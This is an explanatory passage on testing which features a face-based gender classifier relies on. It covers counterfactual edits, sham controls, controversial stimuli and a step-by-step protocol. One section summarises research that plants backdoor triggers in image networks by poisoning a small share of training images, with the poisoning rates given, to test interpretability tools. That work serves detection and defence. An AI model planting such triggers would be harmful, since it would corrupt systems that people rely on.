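Edits can also help to estimate how much of the model's accuracy depends on stubble. In an invented example, a classifier has an AUC of 0.90. Balancing, which reweights the test photographs so that stubble no longer predicts the label, lowers the AUC to 0.80. The formula that Gadgil and colleagues used for skin images divides this drop by the original AUC's margin over chance, so stubble's share is $0.10/0.40$, or 25%. If erasing the stubble from the same photographs lowers the AUC only to 0.85, the share is 12.5%.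 The difference would suggest that features accompanying stubble account for much of the 25%.

### Checking the edit

All of these calculations assume that the editor changed only what the researcher intended. An easy first check is to subtract one picture from the other and look at where they differ. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* presents its counterfactual images this way. If an edit to the chin also changed the area around the eyes, that would be a warning. Raters who don't know which copy is which can also score both copies for other features, such as age, skin tone and jaw width.

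These checks can miss a faint texture left by the editing program. To measure how much this texture affects the score, the researcher can make a sham edit, in which the same program redraws the chin without adding stubble, and score the result. If the sham edit raises the score by 0.05, stubble accounts for only about 0.35 of the 0.40 increase. If a sham edit of the eyebrows raises the score by 0.02, the test has found no effect of eyebrow thickness.

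*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) includes a similar control. The researchers trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, using datasets in which the diagnosis was linked to the view from which the X-ray was taken, at ten strengths from 0.50 to 0.95. For each test image, they generated a copy with a different view and compared its score with those of the original and of a control image altered at random without the generator. The paired images revealed that classifiers relied on the view, a reliance that accuracy measures had not detected.

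They then tried to reduce this reliance by adding generated images to the training set. They tested the result with a different generator, because the classifier might have adapted to the first generator's edits while still relying on the view. The same precaution makes sense for faces. If two editors that work differently both produce an effect of about 0.40, it is less likely to come from a hidden texture added by one of them. Photographs of the same men before and after shaving would be even better, provided that the camera and lighting stayed the same.

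### Images that make two explanations disagree

The 2×2 test works when there are two features and someone can edit both. Other explanations may involve many measurements, and two such explanations can predict the scores of ordinary photographs equally well. Joshi and colleagues compare such cases to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

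Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, built the equivalent of a magnet for image models. They used optimisation to make images that two models classify differently. Suppose that model A should read a handwritten digit as 3 and model B should read it as 7. In its simplest form, the search maximises

$$c(x) = \min\bigl\{p_A(3\mid x),\; p_B(7\mid x)\bigr\},$$

where $p_A(3\mid x)$ is the probability that A assigns to "3". The smaller of the two probabilities can be high only if both models are confident in their different answers. People then judge the image, and since they can't agree with both models, the result must count against at least one as an account of human vision. It may count against both. Many of the images made for pairs of standard classifiers looked meaningless to people. The search can also fail, because two models that divide up the possible images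 in the same way never disagree.

Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, applied the idea to faces. They wanted to know what kind of task produces a network that judges the similarity of faces as people do. They trained six networks of the same design, VGG-16, on different tasks:

- Two learned to identify people, one from photographs and one from computer-rendered faces.
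- Two learned to compress and redraw faces, again one from photographs and one from rendered faces.
- One learned inverse rendering, which means recovering the shape, texture, expression, pose and lighting used to draw a rendered face.
- One learned to recognise everyday objects in photographs.

The distance between a network's activations for two faces served as its prediction of how different they look. The researchers then optimised sets of face pairs to make the six networks' predictions differ. In its simple form, the value of a set $\xi$ for identifying network $m$ is

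$$u(\xi,m) = f\Bigl[\psi(\tilde y^{m},\hat y^{m}) - \max_{m'\neq m}\psi(\tilde y^{m},\hat y^{m'})\Bigr].$$

Here $\tilde y^{m}$ and $\hat y^{m}$ are the predictions of two copies of the network trained from different random starting weights, and $\psi$ measures how well one list of predictions matches another. The function $f$ rises with the difference in brackets and gives most weight to cases where a rival matches better. A set therefore scores highly if the second copy predicts the first copy's answers better than any rival does. This stops the search from exploiting quirks of a single training run. Before the experiment, the researchers used a third copy to check that the chosen pairs could identify the right network.

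The 864 participants arranged groups of six face pairs by how different the two faces in each pair looked. With randomly chosen rendered faces in front view, no network predicted their answers significantly better than another. Optimised pairs of the same kind revealed clear differences between the networks. With all conditions pooled, the networks trained on inverse rendering, identifying people from photographs and recognising objects did best and were statistically tied.

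Which network performed best depended on the kind of face tested. On rendered faces, inverse rendering and the redrawing network trained on photographs were consistently among the best. On realistic StyleGAN3 faces, the network trained to identify people from photographs did best. An earlier study of six VGG-16 networks, *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022), had found that inverse rendering beat the other five on optimised faces. When more kinds of face were tested, no single network was clearly best, and all six still matched people's judgements much less closely than people matched one another's. Guo and colleagues also note that they trained only one network for each combination of task and training images, so some differences may reflect how similar the training images were to the test faces.

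The study was about human perception, with the networks as candidate explanations of it. The design transfers to a trait model if two proposed rules replace the networks and the classifier replaces the participants. Let $u$ be the amount of stubble and $v$ the thickness of the eyebrows above average, both between 0 and 1, and suppose the rules are

$$r_1 = 0.2 + 0.4u, \qquad r_2 = 0.2 + 0.4v .$$

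If stubble and thick eyebrows always occur together in the photographs, the two rules make identical predictions for them. A search for the face on which the predictions differ most produces one with full stubble and average eyebrows, for which $r_1$ predicts 0.60 and $r_2$ predicts 0.20. The invented classifier in the 2×2 table gives such faces an average score of 0.60, which rules out $r_2$. A score of 0.40 would have counted against both rules.

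With two simple features, the search only rediscovers one cell of the 2×2 table. It becomes worthwhile when each rule combines ten or twenty measurements and nobody can guess where the rules will disagree. The search should follow the two rules' predictions rather than the classifier's own gradient, which could lead it to patterns people can't see. But the rules need programs to measure stubble and eyebrows, and the search can also exploit those programs' errors. Human raters should therefore confirm that the finished faces have one feature without the other.

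### Testing the method on rules that researchers planted

A method can pass every test so far and still miss most of what a model uses. Researchers can estimate how often it misses a feature by building known rules into models and checking whether people using the method find them.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in the object-recognition network ResNet-50, each of which made the network give a particular wrong answer. Four were small pictures pasted into the photograph, such as a smiley face. Four were visual styles, such as wood grain. Four were everyday objects, such as a fork, which made the network more likely to classify the photograph as a cicada. The researchers planted the triggers by altering or relabelling between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 1,500 of the training images for each trigger, then training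 the network a little longer. The pasted pictures and styles then produced the wrong answer at least 82% of the time, and the everyday objects 31% to 43% of the time.

The researchers used nine methods to make images that should reveal the triggers. They recruited 1,000 people, 100 for each method and 100 who looked at the images from all nine. Participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single method, they chose correctly 49% of the time. No method worked for the style triggers. Feature visualisation that adjusts waves instead of pixels, as in Olah and colleagues' standard recipe, showed no convincing sign of success. The 16 heatmap methods had an easier task, because they were given images that already contained a pasted trigger, but most struggled to beat a program that only marks edges.

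*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up in which one team beat the 49% record. Entrants also had to name four everyday objects that the organisers had planted and kept secret. Two of the five entries named all four, but the styles remained hard to find. Both successful entries compared the altered network with a normal one, which helps to separate a planted rule from everything else the network has learned. A classifier that learned its rule from ordinary photographs has no normal version to compare it with, although the same network before training on the trait is a partial substitute.

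A newer benchmark comes closer to human traits. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes 130 object detectors built to give a lower score when a chosen condition is missing. One detects glasses but gives its full score only when the wearer is older. An AI agent investigated each detector by generating and editing images, then described the condition in words. To check a description, the researchers generated ten images that should score high if it was right and ten that should score low. They then counted how many scored as predicted.

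The agent's descriptions were less accurate when the planted condition had a weaker effect. They were also less accurate when the condition contradicted common associations, as in an apron detector that prefers men, probably because the agent's own expectations influenced what it looked for. Ten further detectors had two conditions each. The agent found both conditions 80% of the time when the detector required both, but only 20% of the time when either was enough, though these percentages are rough because there were only five detectors of each kind. Li and colleagues think the agent stopped looking once it had found one sufficient condition. That would be a serious problem for a gender classifier, since stubble, short hair or a heavy jaw may each be enough to raise the score.

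A method that finds planted rules may not find learned ones. Casper and colleagues warn that planting usually creates a strong link between the trigger and the answer, which could make the trigger much easier to find than a real fault. A learned rule may combine many weak, unnamed features. However, one team in the competition found that maximising a class score tended to show the ordinary features of the class and hide the planted one. A method could therefore miss a planted trigger and still show the main features that a model uses.

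A more relevant test would plant rules in copies of the trait classifier itself. A researcher could link glasses to the "male" label at several strengths, as the chest X-ray study did with the view, and include one copy with no link. Running the whole procedure on these copies, with viewers who don't know about the glasses, would show the weakest rule it can detect and how often it wrongly detects one. Linking glasses to the label doesn't guarantee that the classifier will use them. In the coloured-bar experiment by Goyal and colleagues, colour matched the label 90% of the time and still had no effect. The researcher should therefore first paste identical glasses onto test photographs and confirm that the score changes.

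### A protocol for one classifier

The steps below apply to a single classifier of perceived gender. The figures are invented, and the wording in each row also depends on the rows above it.

| Step | Wording that a pass permits |
|---|---|
| 1. State where the labels came from, measure accuracy on new photographs, and divide the remaining photographs between finding features and testing them. | "The model predicts annotators' judgements of gender with an AUC of 0.90." |
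| 2. Plant rules of several strengths in copies of the model and run the whole procedure on them. | "The procedure found planted rules that changed the score by at least 0.10." |
| 3. Make morphs from many starting faces with two generators, and compare them with random directions and a model trained on shuffled labels. Run the similarity check to see whether the network processes the morphs as it does photographs. | "These images raise the model's score." |
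| 4. Have independent viewers name the difference, and have new viewers sort other morphs using only those words. | "Viewers described the higher-scoring faces as having more stubble." |
| 5. Have raters measure stubble in the photographs set aside for testing. | "Photographs with more stubble tend to receive higher scores." |
| 6. Edit stubble and its likely companions separately, with sham edits and a second editor. | "Adding stubble raised the score by 0.40 on average in these photographs." |
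| 7. Run faces for which the best rival explanations predict different scores. | "On these faces, stubble predicts the score better than eyebrow thickness does." |
| 8. Balance stubble across the test set, and separately erase it from the photographs. | "Erasing stubble removes 12.5% of the model's performance above chance on this test set." |
| 9. Measure stubble in new people whose recorded gender does not come from anyone's judgement of the photograph. | "In this population, stubble is more common among men." |

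Step 9 does not depend on the steps before it. Steps 5 and 6 can also produce different results. If eyebrow thickness goes with high scores but editing it has no effect, the accurate wording is that thick eyebrows accompany high scores and the tested edits did not change the score. The reverse can also happen. In the earlier lighting example, the dark forehead had no relationship with the trait on its own but still affected the score. A researcher with a good reason to suspect such a feature should edit it even if it fails step 5.

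None of these results justifies the claim that the model recognises men by their stubble, because a classifier that responds strongly to stubble must still classify men who have none. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about language models. If changing an internal signal makes a model refuse a request, the signal affects refusal under the tested conditions, but it may not be *the* mechanism of refusal.
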